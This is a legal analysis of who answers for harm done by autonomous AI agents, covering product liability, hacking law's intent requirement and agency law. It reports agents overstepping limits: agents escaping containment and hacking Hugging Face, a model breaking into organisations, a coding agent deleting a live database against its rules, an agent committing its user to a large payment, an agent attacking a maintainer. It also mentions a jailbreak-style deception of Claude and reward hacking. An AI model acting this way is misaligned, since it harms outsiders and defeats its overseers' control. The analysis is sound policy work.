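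The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an agent. It treats software as a product, so manufacturers are liable for its defects even if they were not at fault. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. To make proof easier, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

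This protection has two limits. First, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. This could help a developer whose agent does something new. Second, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for business, or loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face therefore could not recover the cost of its clean-up, PocketOS could not claim for its database, and a traveller could not claim the price of a wrong ticket.

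| Law or ruling | Who answers | Ground | Applied to an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Whoever another law makes liable | None of its own | No known decision |
| Moffatt | The deployer | Careless misstatement | No, a chatbot |
| German ruling | Google, as developer and deployer | The summaries are its own statements | No, search summaries |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | The developer | Access without Amazon's permission | Yes, but under appeal |
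| Electronic-agent rules | The person whose program makes the contract | Contract | Unsettled for modern agents |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Defect, without fault | Not yet in use |

### The Phantom Agent

These laws and rulings do not share a theory of why autonomy should not matter. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at a Stanford legal research centre, offer one in a white paper that Lee and colleagues summarise. Gervais and Nay call an AI system a "phantom agent" because its actions affect people's legal rights, but the law does not recognise it as someone who can be held responsible.

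Gervais and Nay separate three things that arguments about AI often confuse: status, attribution and governance. Status is whether something is a legal person, and they would not give AI systems that status. Attribution is how the law assigns an act or an intention to someone. Governance is the practical means of control, such as liability, regulation and insurance. They argue mainly that attribution does not depend on status. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and infer people's intentions from what they do. So a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a developer, deployer or user.

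They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

- the agent's autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a person directed and what the agent did
- how persistently it pursued a goal past obstacles
- whether its designers made it to win people's trust or emotional engagement
- how hard its behavior is to explain or reconstruct
- where it operates, for example in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people

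A company that wants to blame its agent would normally stress the first factor. Under this framework, the court examines the gap when deciding whether the conduct was intentional. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, would score highly on initiative and persistence.

Courts have not adopted the five factors as a test, but Lee and colleagues find some support for the wider argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed on ordinary grounds, including product design and foreseeability, without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. But the court neither ruled on whether the claims were true nor adopted a theory of artificial intention.

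The framework is better at showing whose act something was than whether that person did anything wrong, because an agent can show initiative and persistence even if its deployer took great care. There must also be someone to attribute the act to. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that such liability can work for a company like OpenAI, but argues that it does not cover agents with no owner.

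### What a claimant still has to prove

Even if a company can't use "the AI did it" as a defence, it can still win, because the claimant has to prove carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the loss. Autonomy probably makes carelessness the hardest of these three to prove, because an autonomous agent can do things that nobody foresaw.

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen every detail, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Liability therefore depends heavily on how a court describes what happened. OpenAI's agents getting out and hacking someone was foreseeable, but hundreds of them organising themselves to attack Hugging Face was much less so. AB 316 would not settle which description to use. A company could not defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no careful company would have expected such an act.

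This still leaves the claimant better off, because the argument is now about what the company knew and did. In OpenAI's case, it would depend on the warnings that staff had by 27 June. Claimants should also have less difficulty over time, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. FKKS expects that courts may later consider it negligent to run agents with as little oversight as some companies now think reasonable. Until then, the first victims of a new kind of agent behavior are the most likely to go without compensation.

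An agent's autonomy can make a defect easier or harder to prove. FKKS says courts will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Adding an approval step is a good candidate for such a design, so high autonomy can help the claimant. It is harder to prove that the agent's judgement was defective. If a booking agent handles 999 trips well and ruins one, the claimant may be unable to reproduce the failure, and the developer can reply that a product does not have to be perfect. US product liability law also developed around physical goods and may not cover every agent.

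Good logs can usually show that an agent did the damage, but it can be harder to show that the damage would not have happened without a particular mistake by the company. Suppose one of the organisations that Claude Mythos 5 broke into sued Anthropic for wrongly telling the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic could argue that this mistake did not cause the break-in, citing its later experiments as evidence that the model would have carried on anyway. That evidence is limited, because the experiments restarted the model partway through its run and so do not show what a correct prompt would have done. The victim would still do better to sue over the internet connection itself, because without it the model could not have reached the victim's systems, whatever it had been told.

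## What happens when the law asks what someone intended?

Andrew Ferguson's view that an AI agent is a tool works well when a claimant only has to show carelessness, a defect or a broken contract. It works less well for offences that require intent. A tool has no intentions, so a prosecutor has to find the intent in a person, and if no person wanted the agent to break into a computer, there may be no crime. Similarly, if a crane's load accidentally swings into a neighbour's house, the owner may have to pay for the damage, but nobody is guilty of vandalism. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

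Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point on 30 September 2026 at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI". He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

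Swapping the words matters because of how US law convicts companies. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court decided in 1909 that a company can be guilty of a crime its employee committed on the job. The intention comes from the employee, and an AI agent cannot supply it because it has no legal personality. A company may therefore be better off in a criminal case with a tool than with an employee, which is the opposite of what Ferguson wants.

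### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The broadest offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". The Hugging Face attack fits nearly all of that description.

"Whoever" includes companies, since the Act defines a person to include firms and corporations. A company can also access a computer through its software. In Amazon v. Perplexity, where the injunction rested partly on this Act, the court treated the shopping agent's logins as Perplexity's own access. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every computer on the internet. OpenAI's agents had no authorisation to enter Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained information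 when they downloaded private code.

The difficult word in the offence is "intentionally". Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in 1986 so that prosecutors would focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files. Perplexity built its agent to log in to Amazon, but OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only test machines.

The Justice Department's guidance makes a prosecution harder still because, Johnson reports, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says the Hugging Face attack involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, and OpenAI says it learned of them only afterwards. Anthropic has a different defence, since its staff ordered an attack but believed the target was fictional.

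Other parts of the Act set a lower standard, but only for the damage. One offence covers recklessly causing damage, and another requires no proof of fault for the damage. Both still require intentional, unauthorised access.

A case about a much simpler program shows why intent to gain access matters. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it crashed thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not that he intended the damage. Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had not asked for access to any outsider's computer.

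Victims who sue under the Act face the same obstacle, because they must first prove a violation. They also can't sue under it over negligently designed software. California's computer-access law is somewhat wider, because it also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer. That wording fits a company whose agents accessed the computer, but the company must still have acted knowingly.

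A California court may soon have to consider such questions. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's law on 29 September. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

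A federal prosecution looks less likely. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. As of late July, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) had found no cases on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

### Three companies, one break-in

Suppose three travel companies each deploy an agent that breaks into a hotel's reservation system and deletes the same bookings, causing the same loss. The first company ordered the break-in. The second had seen its agent do this in tests when a hotel was full, and launched it anyway. The third had tested its agent carefully and never seen it do this.

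The first company is guilty, however autonomous its agent was. Under federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves can be punished as if they had done it. The same principle applies to an adult who sends a small child to steal.

Something close to this has happened. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few. People chose the targets and built a framework that split the work among several Claude agents, which found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to decide whether to move from scouting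 to breaking in.

This was a multi-agent system with a lot of autonomy, but neither feature makes the people less guilty, because they wanted the break-ins and approved the main steps. They had also deceived Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. If guilt depended on what the agents appeared to believe, the campaign would look innocent and the Hugging Face attack would look guilty, since many of the agents in that attack wrote that they were outside their task. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* treats the two attacks as different in kind because OpenAI's agents acted outside their developer's intentions, and that difference also decides the criminal case.

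The second company is the hardest to classify. It was reckless, meaning it knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. Kajunju thinks another incident after several would be at least "knowing".

That conclusion does not seem to follow. Knowing that an agent might break into a hotel is different from knowing that it is breaking into this one, and the Act's main offence requires intention, not just knowledge. Kajunju's argument better supports a finding of recklessness, which the Act punishes only after an intentional access.

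A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird describe as consciously avoiding confirmation of facts that would reveal unlawful conduct. The Supreme Court's 2011 *Global-Tech* decision required that a defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that switched off its logs because it expected them to show break-ins might meet that test, but one that merely neglected to read them probably would not. Even if the test is met, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and it is doubtful that it can also substitute for an intention to enter the hotel's system.

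The third company has committed no crime under the Act, and that seems right, because prison is for people who did something blameworthy. The company may still have to compensate the hotel if the law imposes strict liability. The gap in the law is therefore narrower than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests, and mainly involves companies that saw the danger and went ahead.

### Judging conduct instead of minds

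In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin say they think current AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could gain immunity by replacing a person with an AI system. They propose using objective standards instead, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. Because an AI system cannot pay damages or take precautions, the people and companies that design, deploy and use it would have to meet these standards.

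Their best argument concerns why the law considers intention. In US defamation law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin say this rule keeps people from being too afraid of lawsuits to discuss public affairs. A program doesn't fear lawsuits, so they would treat a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a politician more like a defective product than a careless journalist.

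The argument applies only partly to hacking. The intent requirement in hacking law protects people from punishment for accidents, and the engineer who deployed an AI agent still needs that protection even though the agent does not. Objective standards are therefore easier to defend when the result is compensation or a fine for the company than when someone could go to prison.

Ayres and Balkin's methods include presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, as the law sometimes does. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution bars a judge from telling a criminal jury to presume this, because the prosecution has to prove intention. A jury can still infer intention from the evidence, but if an AI agent did something its deployer had forbidden, the evidence may suggest that the deployer didn't intend it.

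Congress can avoid the question of intent by making carelessness an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he meant to endanger anyone.

### Proposed changes to hacking law

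Ohm's proposals at the hearing take a similar approach. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. The Act already allows private lawsuits, so the amendment would help only if it also removed or loosened the requirement that access be intentional. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths and, according to Liu, for damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because the agents mostly exposed information, but a wider right to sue could.

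Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm sees existing negligence and consumer protection law as possible routes to accountability. His doubts are about criminal law, where the standard of intent was written for humans.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill has been introduced, while LaCasse reports only plans to introduce it. According to Roll Call, Hawley wants AI companies to be liable for reckless design and users to be liable for reckless deployment.

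*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), from a Taiwanese outlet, gives the most detailed account. It reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so developers could be liable even if they were not reckless. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which would be a severe penalty for carelessness. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. If the final text keeps this requirement, it could fail to cover the second travel company, which knew only that its agent might cause such damage.

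| Travel company | Main hacking offence today | Hawley–Murphy bill, as reported | Negligence claim by the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the break-in | Guilty | Guilty | Unnecessary, since the harm was intentional |
| Knew the risk and ignored it | Probably not guilty | Probably liable, depending on the wording | Likely to succeed |
| Neither intended nor foresaw it | Not guilty | Not liable as an operator | Succeeds only if a careful company would have foreseen it |

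The third company might be liable under the bill if it had also developed the agent and should have known that the agent could hack. Since many capable agents can now find and use software flaws, most developers would meet that condition. Their liability would then depend on whether they took reasonable precautions.

Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, because laws like this are supposed to treat all technologies alike. But an offence of recklessly causing a break-in would not have to mention AI, and could also apply to someone who carelessly released a program like Morris's. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed a purely civil alternative, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

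### Crimes defined by purpose

Objective standards do not work for every offence. Burglary traditionally means entering a building to commit a crime inside, and fraud requires a plan to deceive. Without that purpose, the act is a different and usually less serious wrong. Competition law raises a related problem when it requires an agreement between companies.

Suppose that an agent copies a defence contractor's files to cheat on a test, and that the spies of 2025 had copied the same files. The contractor loses the same secrets in both cases, but convicting the company behind the agent of espionage would be misleading, because nobody there was working for a foreign government or trying to harm the country. A court could reasonably find that the company had failed to control a dangerous system, and Congress could make that a separate crime with its own penalty. Ayres and Balkin's approach can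 therefore support a new offence alongside espionage, but it cannot establish that a careless company was spying.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts use evidence from the agent without treating it as having a mind. How strongly a system pursued its goal would stand in for intent, how well it predicted consequences would stand in for foresight, and what safety features it had would stand in for care. Courts would then trace these properties back to the people who chose them.

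This works best for judging care, because someone decides which safeguards to install. It is riskier for judging intent. The agents' persistence at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI wanted persistent agents, but not that it wanted this attack.

### Does a company know what its agents "knew"?

If what OpenAI's agents wrote about exceeding their task counts as OpenAI's knowledge, the company knew the access was unauthorised while it was happening. Three comparisons lead to different conclusions about whether it counts.

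If an agent is like an employee, what it knows usually counts as the company's knowledge, at least when it concerns the agent's work. If its transcript is like a document in a filing cabinet, the company doesn't know what the transcript contains until someone reads it, although a careful company might have read it sooner. If the agent is like an ordinary program, the relevant knowledge is its programmer's.

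Singapore's highest court took the last approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the other side must have known of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades, and found that he had not known of the mistake. It relied on the program being deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. A language model's developer does not write out its responses in advance, and may never have thought about the situation the agent ended up in.

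The filing-cabinet comparison seems the most accurate for criminal law. A transcript is text that a company possesses, and the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Treating a transcript as the company's own knowledge could also make the company guilty over a sentence nobody had read. But companies should not benefit from deliberately leaving transcripts unread. Once an employee reads an alert from a monitoring tool, as happened at OpenAI in June, the ordinary rules about employees apply to what that person knows.

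The number of agents could matter if courts add their knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. An appeals court accepted that the bank could know the reporting rules through one employee and the facts of the withdrawals through another. Later courts have been wary of combining knowledge this way to prove a guilty state of mind. With AI agents, one might record that a server belongs to a stranger, while another breaks into it without that information. Neither transcript would show a knowing break-in, but the two together might appear to. At Hugging Face, individual agents had written that they were going too far, so there was no need to combine what different agents knew.

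Mukherjee and Chang argue that using many agents turns a responsibility gap into an "accountability chasm". In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The extra agents make the copying harder to trace. But the user would have been just as unaware if the first agent had done the copying itself, so the problem of intention comes from the agent's autonomy rather than the number of agents.

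Running many agents can also affect what a person knows, even if the agents never communicate. Suppose each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, independently of the others. A company that runs it once can reasonably expect no break-in. With 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one is about 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. Criminal law often counts practical certainty about a result as knowledge, so a company that had measured this risk and went ahead with 50,000 runs could be said to know that a break-in would happen.

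Courts would probably hesitate to go that far. A firm building hundreds of miles of motorway may be almost sure that a worker will die in an accident, but we do not say it knowingly kills that worker if it takes proper precautions. The figures would be much stronger evidence of recklessness if the company had measured the risk, could have reduced it cheaply, and started all 50,000 runs anyway.

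## What changes when a person hands over a goal instead of an instruction?

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Yao, drawing on a New York Times report from March 2026, writes that while Heyneman slept, the agent contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

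Only one AI agent was involved, so the problem did not come from the number of agents. Heyneman had set the goal but had not asked for the sponsorship. If the agent had only drafted a reply to the businessman, Heyneman would have seen the price and deleted the draft. Because he let the agent choose how to reach the goal, someone had to work out which actions his request covered. Courts have long dealt with that question, but only when the helper was a person or an organisation.

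### The law of agency

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is the standard guide to US agency law and summarizes law made by judges. Courts rely on it heavily, though it does not bind them. An agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, asks another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees.

An agent given a goal has authority to do what the principal asked and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant could use the postal service for $75 or UPS for $100, but chooses FedEx for $150. Desai and Riedl think the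 assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions. If the assistant paid for the delivery, the boss would have to reimburse them. A human agent who had promised $31,000 on Heyneman's behalf would have found it much harder to show that they reasonably believed he wanted this.

Agents also owe their principals loyalty. They may not take secret commissions, help a competitor or use the principal's confidential information for themselves. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't need to list everything the agent must not do. Agents must act with care and pass on facts that the principal would want to know.

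Other rules protect outsiders. A contract binds a principal who gave the outsider good reason to trust the agent's authority, and an agent who hides that they are working for someone else becomes a party to the contract too. An employer's vicarious liability covers only wrongs within the scope of employment. Courts usually hold the employer liable for an accident on a detour, such as a delivery driver stopping for lunch, but not on a frolic, such as the driver spending the afternoon visiting a friend in another town.

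Under the Restatement, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because only people and bodies with legal capacity, such as companies, can be agents or principals. An official comment classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Software cannot consent to the relationship and has no money to pay for a breach of duty. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal or the outsider may be able to recover the loss from that agent, but Heyneman and the organisers could seek recovery only from each other or the companies behind the software.

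The comment may not settle the question. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that it includes the qualifier "at present" and cites only one article in support, although other scholars had disagreed. One proposal is to apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous.

That could leave victims worse off, because a company could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, adds that principals are less likely to be liable for agents they control less, so companies could reduce their liability by supervising their AI agents less.

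### Old problems without the old remedies

Kolt uses agency law and economists' work on delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, though he does not want courts to apply agency law to them directly. His main example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said what to sell, how to advertise it or which risks are acceptable.

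Handing an agent a goal creates three problems that employers and investors already know. The first is hidden information: the user can't easily tell in advance whether the agent is up to the job, and afterward can see the profit in the bank balance but not whether the agent cheated customers to make it. The second is discretion, because the agent has to interpret a vague goal. The third is loyalty. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build them seek profit, and an agent might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to personalise advertising.

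Kolt argues that the usual remedies work poorly on software:

- **Pay.** A company can give its chief executive shares so that they profit when shareholders do. An AI agent does not care about money unless someone makes it care, and that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.
- **Monitoring.** AI agents can act too fast, too often and too strangely for people to follow. Other AI systems could watch them, but those can fail in the same ways.
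- **Punishment.** Nobody can fine or imprison software. A user can switch an agent off, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.

Kolt is right that a user can't discipline an agent with a bonus or a fine. But rewards do shape AI models during training, as OpenAI found when it unintentionally rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Developers control these rewards and apply them before the agent starts work, which is a reason to give developers more responsibility as agents become more autonomous.

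The Hugging Face attack only partly supports Kolt's point about monitoring. OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to its source. The tests continued because people made a poor decision, not because the agents were too fast to follow.

Kolt would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also draws on agency law, under which a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. Applied to AI, this would avoid the perverse incentive Oliver identified, because failing to supervise an agent would increase a company's exposure to claims rather than reduce it. Kolt also questions whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when AI agents' behavior is so hard to predict.

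### Building the limits into software

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that AI agents are not legal agents and do not fear penalties, but they think Kolt pays too little attention to what engineers can do about this. Agency law relies on penalties because a human agent can always disobey, whereas engineers can build software so that some kinds of disobedience are impossible. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them.

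Desai and Riedl's main candidate is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests one program will accept from another. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy two pints of blueberries from a particular shop for no more than $4 each. The agent can't complete the purchase unless the shop's system accepts the order. The shop can refuse orders from unknown agents, and a payment company can refuse to pay more than the user approved, as Mastercard's system did in the November flight trial. Desai and Riedl also point out that a program has little room to disobey when it is made to report information that a human agent would have plenty of opportunity to hide from the principal.

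This argument is convincing when every harmful action has to pass through a checkpoint that someone controls. A payment limit would reliably stop an agent from buying a $900 ticket with a $600 budget. It would not have helped Heyneman, because his agent made a promise that required no payment. It also would not stop an agent from buying a cheap ticket to the wrong city.

Agents can also bypass a checkpoint. Perplexity's shopping agent used customers' own accounts to buy from Amazon without Amazon's permission, so an agent does not always need the seller's cooperation. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape an environment meant to contain them. Technical barriers can constrain an agent more tightly than the threat of a lawsuit constrains a person, but only if the agent cannot get past them.

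Desai and Riedl think engineering has left some problems unsolved. In the standard computer-science account, an agent tries to achieve an objective that its programmer has set. The account does not cover what outsiders know about the arrangement or what happens if the agent exceeds its authority. It also lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, which Desai and Riedl want developers to include when they train models.

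### Whose side is the agent on?

Training an agent to be loyal is difficult when several parties control it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists four false beliefs that come from comparing AI agents with human ones:

- **"An AI agent is my agent."** If anyone is the user's legal agent, it is the company that provides the service.
- **"It is more loyal than a person."** It may have no selfish motives, but it follows rules set by the model's trainer, the company hosting it and the developer of the product, as well as its user.
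- **"Agency law would make it loyal."** The threat of liability can influence the provider, but it has no direct effect on the model.
- **"It owes me the duties that a human agent would."** Providers can use their terms of service to narrow these duties and limit what users can claim. Estate agents and lawyers have licensing rules that they cannot contract out of, but most services that use AI agents do not.

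The paper illustrates divided loyalty with LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to represent new authors. LitAI's software might favour LitAI's partner publishers over those that would offer the author more. If LitAI is the author's legal agent, this is an ordinary breach of its duty of loyalty, although the author may never find out.

Some divided loyalty is desirable, however. If a homeowner asks an estate agent to hide a crack from buyers, the estate agent may refuse for fear of losing their licence. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so it will refuse only if its developer has trained or instructed it not to help with fraud, even when the user insists. Complete loyalty to the user would remove that protection for the buyer.

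Terms of service matter for any plan to make providers liable because a provider may be able to use them to shift losses back to the user, although they would not normally stop an injured outsider from suing. The paper also warns that providers can make users approve an agent's actions and then treat any harm as the user's own decision. If the user has no realistic chance of spotting the problem, an approval step can therefore shift liability without making anyone safer.

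### Should liability follow autonomy?

Soder and colleagues propose that a user's liability for an AI agent should depend on how much control the user has over it. They model this on the protection that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act gives the user of a self-driving car. Applied to the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, the proposal would give most of the responsibility to a user who plans each step and very little to one who can only observe.

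This is a sensible starting point, because it is unfair to blame people for things they could not prevent. But the comparison with cars has two weaknesses. A car must pass an official self-driving test before its user gets this protection, whereas anyone can let a coding agent run unsupervised. A passenger also has little influence over how a car drives, while a company that deploys an AI agent often chooses its permissions, budget and level of supervision. If liability depended only on control at the moment of the accident, that company could avoid liability by choosing not to supervise the agent.

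Yao classifies the interaction between the person and the system at the step that caused the harm, instead of giving the whole system a level. Each kind of interaction corresponds to a relationship that courts already recognize.

| What the person did | Comparison | Where Yao would put liability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled each step | Someone using a product | Ordinary rules on defects and warnings |
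| Set the goal and left the means to the AI agent | A client hiring an independent contractor | Mainly the developer or deployer, if it allowed high-risk actions without adequate limits |
| Followed the AI system's advice | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional if the system made its uncertainty clear, the developer if it did not |
| Had no part in the aim the agent was pursuing | An employer whose employee is on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

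To choose between these, a court would use the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful action? Was the action within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was connected to Heyneman's goal because it was a way of getting him into the event. Yao would compare him to a client whose contractor had chosen a bad method. The company that supplied the agent might be liable for letting it commit him to a large payment without a spending limit or confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts. This does not settle whether the organisers could have held him to the deal.

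Yao's comparison with a frolic is less persuasive. An employee on a frolic has put their own interests ahead of the job, but an AI agent has no personal interests to pursue. *Agents Aren't Agents* therefore takes the opposite view, that it is more natural to treat everything an AI agent does as within its job. Both approaches make the provider liable, but the difference would matter to a business that deployed another company's agent. That business would escape liability for a frolic, but if a court treated it as the employer and everything the agent did as part of the job, it would always be liable.

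### The deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent broke written safety rules when it deleted PocketOS's live database. If a human employee had done the same, PocketOS could have dismissed them and perhaps sued them. But the company might still have been liable to customers who lost data, because an employee who breaks a rule can still be acting within the scope of their job.

Yao's questions lead to a similar answer if the log shows that the agent deleted the storage to fix its login problem. The deletion would then be a bad means to an assigned end. It was also irreversible, and nobody had confirmed it. The coding agent's developer might be liable for not requiring confirmation, and PocketOS might bear part of the loss for leaving a powerful key where the agent could find it. It is harder to say whether the agent had permission, because the key worked but PocketOS had not given it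 to the agent for this purpose.

An autonomy scale applied only to those nine seconds would leave out PocketOS's part in the accident. Nobody at the company could have stopped the agent in that time, but they could have moved the key the week before.

The accident is good evidence for Desai and Riedl's argument. A written rule works only if the agent follows it, whereas a key that could not delete live data would have protected the database whatever the agent did. As agents get more autonomy, even a company that uses only one needs to rely less on telling it what not to do and more on limiting what it can do.

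### The attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, a coding agent attacked a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. The agent's operator later came forward. According to Yao's summary, the operator had asked for bug fixes, replies and a blog, but not for an attack on anyone.

Yao divides the incident into three stages. The operator set a lawful goal and left the means to the agent. The agent then drifted from that goal when it turned a rejection into a personal attack. Finally, it published the attack without anyone checking it. Yao thinks the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could still be mainly responsible if the system let the agent publish harmful claims about people without review.

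The operator chose an arrangement that left them almost no control over the post. An autonomy scale would seem to count that lack of control in their favour, so Kolt's comparison with careless supervision fits better. Even without predicting this particular attack, the operator could have foreseen that an agent that replies to people and writes a blog might write something harmful about one of them. A newspaper owner who let a new reporter publish articles about named people that nobody had checked could hardly blame the reporter's independence. In California, AB 316 would also prevent the operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defence.

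The volunteer would still need a legal claim, such as defamation, which generally requires a false statement of fact. An insulting opinion would not be enough, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

### What is an approval step worth?

Many of these arguments depend on whether a careful company would have made its agent ask before acting. US courts sometimes decide such questions with a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Under this test, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the result. Courts rarely have exact figures, and the ones below are illustrative.

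Suppose that having a person approve an agent's action costs $2. Without approval, each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $5 per action. If approval would prevent that loss, it is worth the $2.

Volume does not change this comparison by itself. At 1,000 actions a day, approval costs $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $5,000. But high volume can make the checks less reliable. If each check takes two minutes, 1,000 checks take more than 33 hours, so the company needs five full-time reviewers. They may start clicking "approve" without reading, a risk that Yao acknowledges. If they catch only 30% of the harmful actions, approval prevents $1.50 of expected loss per action, which is less than the $2 it costs.

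Speed can make human approval less or more worthwhile. Waiting for a person may cost the business money, but a fast agent may repeat a mistake several times before anyone notices.

| Illustrative case | Cost of approval per action | Expected loss it prevents | Worth it? |
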